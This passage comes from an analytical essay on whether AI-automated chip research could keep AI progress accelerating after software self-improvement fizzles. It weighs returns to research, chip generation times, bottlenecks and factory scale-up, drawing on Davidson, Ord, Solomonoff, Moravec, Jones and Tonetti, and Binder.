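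An AI-technology explosion needs only the first two terms. The output term includes factory work, so a large output term would mean a full-stack explosion. Forethought thinks chip production is the loop most likely to sustain acceleration by itself, with a probability of about 80%.

Growth would give little warning of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the economy's steady growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8%, and growth becomes explosive at 13%. An economist who saw growth double over a decade or two might reasonably expect another doubling to take a similar increase in automation, but that increase would take the economy past the threshold.

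### What a fizzled software loop needs from chips

If AI does all software research and software's r is below 1, chip research has to make up the difference. Leaving out the rest of the economy, AI's share of chip research must exceed (1 − r for software) / (r for chips):

| Returns to chip research | Software narrowly fizzles (r = 0.9) | Software clearly fizzles (r = 0.6) | Software is exhausted (r near 0) |
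|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 100% |

A software loop too weak to accelerate on its own still makes it easier for the two loops to accelerate together. At any value of r for chips, a software r of 0.6 reduces the share of chip research that AI has to do by more than half, compared with software that can't improve any further. Even with a software r of 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, AI would need to do only 11% of chip research if r for chips stayed at its historical value of 5.

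The lowest shares may be harder for AI to reach than they look, because f covers the whole field, including manufacturing processes, lithography and materials. If design were 40% of all chip research, for example, and AI did nothing in the other areas, it would have to do a fifth of design work to reach 8% overall.

A more serious problem is that the historical r of 5 may not apply to the research that AI can do. Most of the past gains depended on process and lithography research, while AI will probably automate design first. The model assumes that extra design research can substitute for missing process research, so in the model AI could set off an explosion through design work alone. If design research alone has lower returns, the lower rows of the table are a better guide until AI can also do much of the work in fabs and laboratories.

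The low thresholds also depend on the formula Davidson and colleagues use to combine AI and human work (Cobb–Douglas), in which more work on one task can always make up for less work on another. If AI does 8% of the tasks, its workforce must grow about 5,800-fold to double chip research effort. People would still be doing the other 92% no faster than before, so the later part of that growth seems unlikely to help much.

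Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks of this kind important and acknowledge that the formula rules them out. In an extension of the model, growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The 8% is therefore best read as a point where the combined loop might start to matter, after which AI's share would keep rising.

The limits Trammell describes on dividing up research apply to both software and chip research. The combined loop could ease one of these limits, because faster chips shorten each experiment.

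Ord points out that the model is too pessimistic because it leaves out growth in intelligence. It tracks only how cheaply AI can do research at a human level, so it describes a growing supply of labour. AI could also do research to make itself smarter, and would presumably choose whatever mix of cutting costs and raising intelligence worked best. Ord therefore regards such models as something like a lower bound.

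### From whether to when

The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not how soon. Davidson and colleagues simulate three cases in which the share of automated tasks stays fixed and the model reaches infinity at a finite date:

| What AI does | Sum of the four terms | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 6 |
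| 20% of everything | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | 16 |

The first case is the fastest even though its sum is not the highest, probably because software was already improving much faster than chips or the economy. Full automation keeps software improving at that speed. With 20% automation, software still depends mostly on people and does less to speed up the other fields.

The six-year result, which has attracted the most attention, does not describe a fizzle because it assumes that software's r is 1, so the software loop can almost sustain itself and needs only a small push. With an r of 0.6, the sum falls to 0.93 and growth never explodes. For growth to explode, AI would then have to do just over 6% of everything else instead of 5%, or about 15% if software were exhausted. Just above those thresholds, an explosion could be very slow. Davidson and colleagues say that near the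 threshold output "may take many decades" to reach infinity.

The two-field equations give a rough idea of the timing after a fizzle. The estimates assume that software's r is 0.6, AI does all software research, and r for chips is 5. Chips improve by 37% a year at the start, software grows in proportion, and the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. The table also shows how fast progress has become once chips are 70 times as good, which is roughly how much more energy efficient conventional CMOS chips can still become.

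| AI's share of chip research | Years until the equations reach infinity | Years until chips are 70 times as good | Speed of progress by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 12 | 7 | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 13 times |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 50 times |

At a share of 10%, the combined loop is past its threshold, but progress would accelerate too slowly to look like an explosion. Chips would reach the limit of CMOS after about ten years, with progress only a fifth faster than at the start. Even at 20%, progress would be less than three times as fast by then. These figures overstate the speedup, because r would fall as chips approached the limit.

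AI would therefore have to do about half of all chip research or more for progress to become very fast after a clear fizzle, unless a new kind of chip provided much more room for improvement. AI's share of the work would probably rise as it improved, so the industry could move down the table from a row where little happens to one where progress speeds up within a few years. How quickly that share rises may matter more than the exact value of r.

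The dates in the published simulations are probably too early, partly because the calibration assumes an implausibly high rate of investment. Even the recent growth in the stock of computing power, 3.3-fold a year, would be hard to sustain. Six more years of it would make the stock about 1,300 times as large. Chips that improve 1.4-fold a year would account for less than an eightfold increase, so yearly spending would have to rise more than 160-fold. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues start from slower baseline growth and get later dates.

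The model also has no delay between inventing a better chip and using it, whereas real chips have to be designed, tested and manufactured. Ord shows that if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be super-exponential but cannot be singular. The three-year and six-year results are therefore least reliable near the end, when the model has new generations of chips arriving faster than any fab could make them.

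## How fast could progress get, given how long chips take to make?

A better AI system speeds up chip research only after people have turned its ideas into working chips and used those chips to build the next AI system. This cycle now takes about three years. How fast progress could get depends largely on how much the cycle can be shortened.

### From a better design to a better AI

Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, says that a specialised chip takes about three years to go from first concept to shipment, and that design and verification are taking longer than before. But OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which shows that the design stage can be much shorter.

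A fab then has to make the chip. According to the trade site EMSNow, each wafer goes through as many as 1,400 steps, and this takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for the newest generation, which the industry calls 2-nanometre. Assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an association of component companies.

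Many of the chips on the first wafers don't work, so the fab has to adjust the process until enough of them do. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum, estimates that on advanced processes, getting from tape-out to a commercially acceptable yield (the share of chips that work) takes about a year.

The new chips then join a stock of older ones. NVIDIA reported revenue of $81.6 billion, 85% more than a year before. If its chips also provided 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, the total computing power it sold grew about 2.6-fold. At that rate, the latest nine months of sales make up half of all the computing power the company has ever sold. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, it would take about two years of sales to make up half. Training a new model on the new chips adds roughly three months.

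Improving the manufacturing process takes longer than improving the chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* describes how Rapidus based its 2-nanometre process on one that IBM announced in 2021. Rapidus plans to start mass production in 2027 and reach full volume in 2028. It plans to begin developing its next process in 2026 and start production around 2029.

Even a leading manufacturer needs most of a year to go from first production to large volumes. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 and is bringing five fabs up to volume in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects TSMC's output to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

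TSMC can add capacity faster by converting an existing fab than by building a new one. The newsletter Global Semi Research describes one conversion that should add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Semiconductor Industry Association.

Lithography has the longest delays. Rapidus made its first exposure with an existing model of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine less than four months after delivery. But Ord counts designing a successor to EUV among the feedback loops that take decades.

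| What improves | Main delays today | One trip around the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 9 to 24 months to design, 12 to reach a good yield, 7 to 9 to build up a stock, 3 to train a model | 2½ to 4 years |
| Manufacturing process | 3 years or more to develop, 1 to reach high volume, then training | 4 to 7 years |
| Lithography | Inventing, building and installing a new kind of machine | Decades |

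A company can still release a new chip every year by working on several at once. But this doesn't shorten the loop, because a chip that ships this year uses ideas that engineers or AI systems produced up to three years ago.

### Which delays could shrink

Design has the most room to speed up, because nearly all of it happens on computers. Rapidus wants its AI tools to cut design time by more than half, according to a presentation by Ishimaru. A large AI workforce might cut it to weeks, although verification would still have to wait for long simulations.

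Wafers could also move through fabs faster. Fabs usually process wafers in batches at some steps, so a wafer may wait for others before a machine can start. Rapidus, which processes every wafer singly, promises to cut the 120 days to 50, or 15 for urgent orders. But urgent orders are fast partly because other wafers wait for them, so a fab can't treat every order as urgent.

Single-wafer processing also lets engineers learn from each wafer before starting the next. Rapidus hopes this will cut the time from tape-out to a good yield to between three and six months. Converge Digest reports that in July 2025 Rapidus had working 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after its first wafers entered the line. Those were test transistors, not finished chips, and by August 2026 the company had not published a yield.

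Building up a stock of chips would take less time if each generation improved more. When new chips are ten times as good as the old ones, a tenth as many provide the same computing power. Developers could also shorten their training runs.

Suppose that design takes one month, wafer processing half a month, assembly and testing one month, building up a useful stock two months and training one month. That adds up to five and a half months, assuming the design works the first time and the fab treats everything as urgent. About six months per generation is therefore an optimistic limit for anything like today's fabs. To get down to one month, the industry would need a different way of making chips.

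### Why a minimum delay rules out infinity

The usual equations for an explosion have no generation time. For example, if a technology's level A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year, because every gain immediately helps produce the next.

Ord instead treats progress as a series of trips around the loop, in which a gain becomes useful only when the trip ends. If each trip takes a year and adds A² to A, then A rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, since the percentage gain is larger every year. But A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of trips can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

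The same is true if the trips get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, whether a year or a second.

To reach infinity by a given date, the loop has to complete infinitely many trips before then, so the generation times must add up to a finite total. Approaching zero isn't enough. If the generation times are 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first hundred add up to 5.2 years, the first million add up to 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. If they are 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many trips fit into two years. Ord calls the requirement of a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about dividing a journey into infinitely many parts.

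The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, but this is much easier, since adding 1 on every trip is enough. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold. Since making a chip will always take some minimum time, a loop that depends on new chips can't produce singular growth.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit using equations with a built-in delay. The limit depends on the ratio of how strongly better AI speeds up research to how quickly further improvements get harder to find. This ratio equals r in the simple case where AI does all the research. More researchers make a small extra gain spread through the loop faster, but only up to a point. If r is 5 and a trip through the loop takes three years, a 1% gain can lead to at most a 5% gain three years later, however many AI researchers there are.

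Progress could still be fast even if each generation of chips takes a long time, because the gain per generation could grow. Suppose AI does all chip research, r stays at 5 and the first generation of chips is twice as good as the one before. If all the extra research counted in full, the next three generations would be 3.2, 12 and 6,700 times as good as their predecessors. These four generations, at two or three years each, would cover almost all of the six orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues estimate for chip technology.

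A 6,700-fold improvement in a single generation of chips is unrealistic. Engineers have to test one set of changes before they know what to change next, and the limits Trammell describes on dividing up research would apply well before improvement reached that level. But the example shows that the peak speed depends on both the length of each trip and how much improvement fits into it.

### Solomonoff's model and Moravec's refinement

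Solomonoff's model satisfies the Zeno condition, because in Ord's simplified version the generations last 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

The original version, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts more slowly. Solomonoff assumed that human computer scientists double computing power per dollar every four years, and that a research community twice as large, counting AI researchers, would double it in two. The number of AI researchers grows with spending and with computing power per dollar. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. They take 11.1 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth.

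A hundredfold cut in spending therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he expected the research community to grow at least 100-fold before that point.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total speed. In his model, knowledge grows exponentially if that speed is proportional to knowledge, but becomes infinite in a finite time if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

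The same difference appears in the generation times. Suppose that the first generation takes two years and that each later one is shorter in proportion to the speed of its computers:

| Speed of the nth generation, compared with the first | Generation times in years | Time for infinitely many generations |
|---|---|---|
| n times | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | No limit |
| n² times | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13, ... | 3.3 years |
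| Doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | 4 years |

Moore's Law could therefore weaken from repeated doubling to growth with the square of n, and the model would still reach infinity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, located the border more precisely, just above the first row of the table. Speed that grows as n times the logarithm of n is not quite enough to reach infinity, but n times the square of the logarithm is.

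Both models assume that faster computers shorten every part of a chip generation, but faster thinking by designers doesn't shorten the time it takes to process a wafer. If the first generation takes one year of thinking and one year of manufacturing, and the thinking time halves with each generation, the first four generations take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years. No generation takes less than one year unless manufacturing also gets faster.

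*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, points out that better chips have long made chip design software run faster, yet chip progress has never run out of control. This is weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, since people have done nearly all of it so far. But it shows that faster computers alone don't remove most of the delays.

### The same start with different peaks

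A purely illustrative timeline shows how much the minimum time per chip generation matters. Each generation is twice as good as the last. The first takes 24 months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before until it reaches the minimum. Twenty doublings make the chips about a million times as good.

| Shortest possible generation | Chips after 5 years | Chips after 10 years | Time for twenty doublings |
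|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times as good | About 260 times | 21 years |
| 6 months | 8 times as good | About 8,000 times | 13 years |
| 3 months | 8 times as good | A million times | 9.4 years |
| 1 month | 8 times as good | A million times | 7.3 years |

Chip progress looks the same in these timelines for the first five years. With a six-month floor, it then settles at a fourfold improvement each year, while with a one-month floor, the last eleven doublings happen within 11 months.

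Room for improvement matters just as much. If conventional CMOS chips can improve only about another 70-fold, just six doublings remain. These take 6.1 years with a six-month floor and 5.9 years with a one-month floor, so the shorter floor saves almost no time. A very high peak therefore requires both a much shorter loop and a new kind of chip.

The new kind of chip would probably lengthen the loop at first, because manufacturers would have to develop an unfamiliar process and perhaps new machines, which today takes many years. The timeline assumes that generation times fall smoothly, but switching technologies partway through could add a long pause before the fastest doublings.

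### Could progress double every day?

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective compute could in theory double in about a day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. They present this as a possible upper limit rather than a forecast.

They note that a developer can implement and test some improvements to a trained model within a day, and they cite estimates that particular techniques of this kind are worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. For chip production, they draw a comparison with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. Each fly has a brain, so a physical system that computes can copy itself that fast. Evolution probably hasn't found the fastest possible design, so machines built for rapid copying might copy themselves even faster.

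Chip technology is the weakest part of the argument. Davidson and colleagues admit that it is hard to know whether the technology could double so quickly. They reason only that if factories could make chips in a day, there would be no obvious reason for it to lag behind.

The fruit fly is a poor guide to how fast chip technology could improve. As they point out, a fly's brain can't run many different kinds of software, and flexible computing hardware may take longer to make. A fly also grows from food that other organisms have already made, while a chip needs purified materials and a fab full of machines. More importantly, when a fly population doubles, it has more brains but not better ones. The example is therefore much better evidence for rapid chip production, which belongs to a full-stack explosion, than for rapid improvement in chip technology.

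The software example also applies poorly after a fizzle. Developers can make only so many quick improvements to a trained model before they have to train a new one, and they may have already made most of them before the software-only intelligence explosion fizzled.

Daily doubling would also use up six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology in 20 days. Even if the illustrative timeline had no minimum doubling time, only the twentieth and last doubling would take less than a day. Daily doubling may be physically possible, but chip technology would probably reach its limits before progress became that fast.

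### What "very fast" can reasonably mean

Even if AI progress peaks at a slower rate, it could still be very fast compared with recent progress, in which a GPT-sized jump (about ten doublings of effective compute) takes three years.

Suppose that fabs make a constant number of chips, AI does all software research, and software's r is 0.6. Software then eventually improves 1.5 times as fast as computing power grows. If chip performance doubles every six months, effective compute doubles five times a year, and a GPT-sized jump takes two years. If chip performance doubles every three months, the jump takes one year, and if it doubles every month, the jump takes four months. If it doubles only once a year, the jump takes four years, which is slower than today.

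That last result holds even though chips would be improving twice as fast as they do now, because AI developers have recently gained more from buying additional chips than from better ones. If the number of chips also kept growing at its recent pace, a six-month generation would cut the time for a GPT-sized jump to about 15 months. If software could not improve any further, the same chip improvements would produce much slower progress.

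After a fizzle, "very fast" could reasonably mean a GPT-sized jump every year or two until chips or software ran out of room to improve. A jump every few months would need a radical change in how people make chips, or much larger gains from each generation. Only that faster pace clearly fits Chan and colleagues' loose definition of an explosion, in which years of advances happen in months or less.

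The slower version would still matter a great deal. Ord notes that a steady tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade, with many of the same dangers as an explosion, even if growth never accelerated again. The gains would also start from AI that could already do expert research.

### Why early growth rates can't settle it

We can learn little about the peak from the first years of growth. Ord shows that whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, depends on the whole future course of the loop, including how short the generations eventually become. A few years of data can't confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about what happens later. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, continuing in the same pattern, would never reach infinity.

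Growth rates also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. AI capability could likewise curve upwards on one reasonable scale and follow a straight line on another. Measuring chip progress in calculations per dollar or per watt avoids some of this ambiguity, but it doesn't show how much more capable the resulting AI will be.

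Acceleration can also be hard to see at first. Burtsev finds that a feedback loop that has just become strong enough to amplify its own gains may look like ordinary growth for some time. A weaker loop can still produce fast progress if people put enough money and effort into it. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a loop that sustains its own acceleration may later stop doing so, because its returns can change.

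Burtsev's simulations, which all have a half-year delay but differ in the strength of feedback, start out similar and then diverge widely. AI takes 4.5 to 21 years to reach roughly human-level ability, a fivefold range. Going from there to far greater ability takes anywhere from less than six months to 53 years, a range of more than a hundredfold. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates aren't forecasts, but small differences in feedback do tend to matter more as they compound.

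Generation times would be a better guide than growth rates, since a peak like the one in the one-month timeline can't happen unless generation times become much shorter. So far they have got longer. Futurum reports that fabs took three to six months to get from tape-out to a commercial yield on older processes, and about a year on advanced ones. If that time began to fall with each new process, a much faster peak would become more plausible, even if chips were still improving at their usual pace.

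## Could the slowest steps keep the whole process slow?

Even if chip research has very high returns, one slow step could keep overall progress slow. If a new generation of chips takes a hundred tasks and AI does ninety-nine of them instantly, the chips still won't arrive until people finish the last one. Economists call such tasks weak links. They are a bigger obstacle to an AI-technology explosion than to a software explosion, because better chips depend on many companies, machines and power supplies as well as on code.

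### Output follows the slowest task

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes weak links in its model of the economy. Even if every task but one produced an infinite amount, total output in the model would be no larger than the output of that one task.

How much the slowest steps limit overall speed depends on ρ, the number that sets how easily one input can replace another. At ρ = −1, the formula gives a harmonic average, so if two equally important tasks both run at speed 1 and AI makes one infinitely fast, the average speed rises only to 2.

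Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this to research. In the main example, ρ is −1, a third of research spending goes on machines and the budget is fixed. The formula then sets a maximum speed-up, however brilliant the AI is:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Largest initial speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines already do | 1.44 times |
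| Everything machines already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of what people do | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of what people do | 9 times |
| The same, plus nine tenths of what people do | 225 times |

The top row has the lowest value because much research equipment, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, does no cognitive work, so better AI doesn't speed it up. In chip research, the equivalents are test wafers and the machines that process them.

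In this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines also have to become about 100 times as productive, but if it takes over 80%, they only have to become about 10 times as productive.

The value of −1 comes from an earlier study, where it was roughly the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study was about how researchers on a team complement one another, so it is only indirect evidence about AI and laboratory machines. But experience with computers supports the same conclusion. Benjamin Jones notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

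Even a capped speed-up would matter a lot for chips, because the historical returns to chip research are so high. Suppose AI quadruples research effort on chips, and that effort then keeps growing by 7.4% a year, as before. At an r of 5, and ignoring manufacturing delays, chips would become 70 times as good in about four years instead of eleven or twelve. That would use up roughly all the improvement left in conventional CMOS. By then, though, progress would have slowed from four times its old speed to a little over twice. The slowest steps therefore allow a burst of progress in chips, but they prevent sustained acceleration unless AI keeps taking over more of the work.

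### The economists' case for a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti find that automation has been very important to past growth, but only because it kept spreading to new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little growth by themselves. These figures rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". The results are much weaker if the true rate of automation was half what they estimated.

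They then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even this extreme case takes decades, because growth can't explode until AI has removed the last weak links.

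In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their fast case extrapolates from the computer industry's history, which has no precedent for AI that could do most expert research.

Their simulations also forecast national income, which includes services such as haircuts and nursing as well as chips. In their data, the computer industry would have lost at least 20% of its later productivity growth if it had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, compared with at least 50% for software and retail and at least 57% for motor vehicles. These are lower bounds, so the true gap could be smaller. But they suggest that making better computers has depended less on automating new tasks than most other work has. The case against an AI-technology explosion is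 therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for chip technology.

### How fast the human share must shrink

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because slow tasks hold back research only while people still do them.

A simple version of the condition uses the harmonic average. Suppose AI does a fraction f of research tasks, in unlimited amounts, and people do the rest. Research effort is then proportional to 1/(1 − f)², so halving the human share, 1 − f, quadruples research effort. This happens because half as many slow tasks are left and twice as many people can work on each.

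Meanwhile, improvements get harder to find. For chip performance A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, research effort has to grow in proportion to A^(1/r). Progress accelerates only if automation outpaces this, so that

2 × (rate at which 1 − f shrinks) > (1/r) × (growth rate of A).

Here is an example in which people still do half of all chip research:

| | r = 5 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
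| Extra research needed after each doubling of chip performance | 15% | 70% |
| Human share must fall from 50% to below this after one doubling | 47% | 38% |
| Human share must fall below this after six doublings | 33% | 10% |

At the historical returns, AI would have to take over only a third of the remaining human work over six doublings, which would make chips 64 times as good. With the cautious estimate of r, it would have to take over four fifths. It would have to take over only a little more if tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti's main value for the economy corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. With that value and an r of 5, the human share would have to fall by 9% per doubling instead of 7%.

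The condition fails if there is any task that AI can never do. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, research effort can never exceed 100 times its level when they did half. Acceleration then ends, and long-run progress depends on how fast human researchers improve or grow in number. In one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, people always do 3% of tasks, and economic growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year.

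But chips could reach their physical limits first, after about twenty doublings. At an r of 5, research effort would have to grow only 16-fold over those doublings to keep the pace constant. If it grew a hundredfold, progress could still be several times as fast at the end as at the start. At an r of 1.3, effort would have to grow more than 40,000-fold to keep the pace constant, and the permanent 5% would stop the acceleration long before chips reached their limits.

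Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that people who lose their old tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people must do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. This holds even if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another.

That argument works less well for chip research. A circuit designer can't quickly become a specialist in light-sensitive coatings, especially when much of the knowledge is unwritten. Adding engineers also won't speed up some of the slowest steps, such as the weeks a wafer can spend in a fab.

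Some evidence suggests that the last human tasks will be hard to automate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI has been improving fast enough that this could soon change. But if f rises quickly to 80% and then stalls on the open-ended tasks, the early figures will be a misleading guide to what follows.

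### Are better chips enough without more of them?

In an AI-technology explosion, AI improves chips but people still build the fabs. Whether that is enough for very fast progress depends partly on how much of AI's recent progress has come from using more chips.

AI computing power has recently grown 3.3-fold per year. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.4, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 2.4. If spending and production stopped growing, chip performance would have to double every seven months, rather than every two years, to keep computing power growing at its recent pace.

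Spending can't keep rising this fast for long, since six more years at this pace would multiply it more than 160-fold. That would take Nvidia's revenue alone from its current rate of about $330 billion a year to over $50 trillion, nearly half of what the world now produces in a year.

AI could earn some of this money itself. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the leading AI companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do a professional's work, it might earn $20 or more an hour, and investors would pay for many more chips. But the income per chip would fall as the most valuable office work ran out. Once everyone had the equivalent of 100 experts checking every small decision, another expert would be worth very little.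 Without robots, AI companies might then stop buying chips because new ones would earn less than they cost.

Money is only one of the things that limit how many chips the industry can make and run. An AI chip also needs memory, which a few companies make, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The finished chips need electricity and a data centre with a large enough grid connection. Some of these resources also limit how good a chip can be:

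| Resource | Effect on the quality of chips | Effect on the quantity of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Test wafers and research machines | Limit how fast engineers can improve the process | Little |
| Lithography machines | Limit how small the printed patterns can be | Limit how many wafers fabs can print |
| Memory | Slow memory leaves a fast processor waiting for data | Each chip needs its own supply |
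| Advanced packaging | Limits how closely memory and processors can connect | Limits how many finished chips leave the factory |
| Fab space | Little, once a fab has the right machines | Limits total output |
| Electricity and grid connections | None | Limit how many chips developers can run |
| Money | Pays for research | Pays for everything else |

Limits on power and fab space are weak objections to an AI-technology explosion. If a new chip does ten times as much work per watt, a developer can put it in an existing data centre and get ten times the computing power from the same grid connection. If it also does ten times as much work per square centimetre of silicon, the same fabs produce ten times as much computing power. Shortages of power and space would even encourage companies to put more effort into chip research.

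Memory, packaging and lithography are more serious bottlenecks because they limit both columns. Suppose AI designs a processor that calculates ten times as fast, but memory only becomes twice as fast. On work that constantly moves data, the new system may be little more than twice as fast. The industry has to improve several technologies together, and the one that improves most slowly may limit the overall gain.

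Having so few suppliers makes this worse. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast stacked memory those chips use. If one of these companies expands slowly, adopts AI late or loses a factory, its customers have few alternatives. But concentration could also speed up research. An AI system that learned how TSMC develops its processes would have learned how the industry makes most of its best chips, and only one company would have to trust it.

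Better chips could be enough for fast progress if they improved much faster than they do now. If chip research sped up only a little, slower growth in the number of chips would more than cancel the gain. Progress would then slow further after the fizzle, and it wouldn't speed up until AI could help build chip factories too.

### If progress has to wait for factories

A full-stack explosion adds chip production to the software and chip technology loops. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it could sustain acceleration at about 90%, compared with 75% for the first two loops alone. These estimates imply that if the first two loops fall short, there is about a 60% chance that adding chip production would be enough.

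A full-stack explosion is more likely to accelerate than a software-only one because factories depend less on new ideas. An economy with twice as many workers, tools and factories can produce roughly twice as much. Today, people can reinvest output in factories but can't manufacture more workers. If robots do the work, they can build more robots, fabs and power stations, so production keeps growing even if research stops. Any new ideas then make growth accelerate. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

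An industrial explosion is the growth of a whole economy through AI and robots. Binder estimates its speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. He calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could make more of everything it needs, including its own machines. He assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology.

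| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests nearly everything | About a year |
| The same, including construction delays | Well under two years |
| It reinvests half and people consume the rest | 20 months |
| It burns no fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |

Annual doubling would be far faster than the growth of today's economy, whose output takes decades to double. But the number of AI chips has recently grown even faster, because the chip industry has been taking a larger share of the economy. Annual doubling would let the number of chips keep growing after money and power would otherwise have run short, but AI progress would not become much faster than it has been without better production methods or better chips as well. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that the physical economy could eventually double every week, but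 such growth would need technology far beyond that of 2017.

Getting started would also take years. Even if AI could do all human cognitive work today, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. An automated economy would also need many more robots than exist, and the machines that make robots are scarce too. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, would limit output to about 500,000 robots a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

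Reducers also show a weakness in Binder's method. His tables measure how much an industry buys, but not whether the few companies that make a crucial part can expand. A machine that only ASML can build may account for a tiny fraction of the economy's output and still delay every advanced fab. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of chips and robots would barely change the growth rate, but this doesn't show what would happen if nobody could supply a crucial part for three years.

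According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect this slower route predict a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven mainly by chips and robots, with little contribution from the software loop. An optimist about chips would predict something similar after a fizzle.

### Fast capability and slow effects

AI could also become much more capable while the rest of society changes slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation.

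*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same three authors, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such inventions can change the world and still take decades to spread, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

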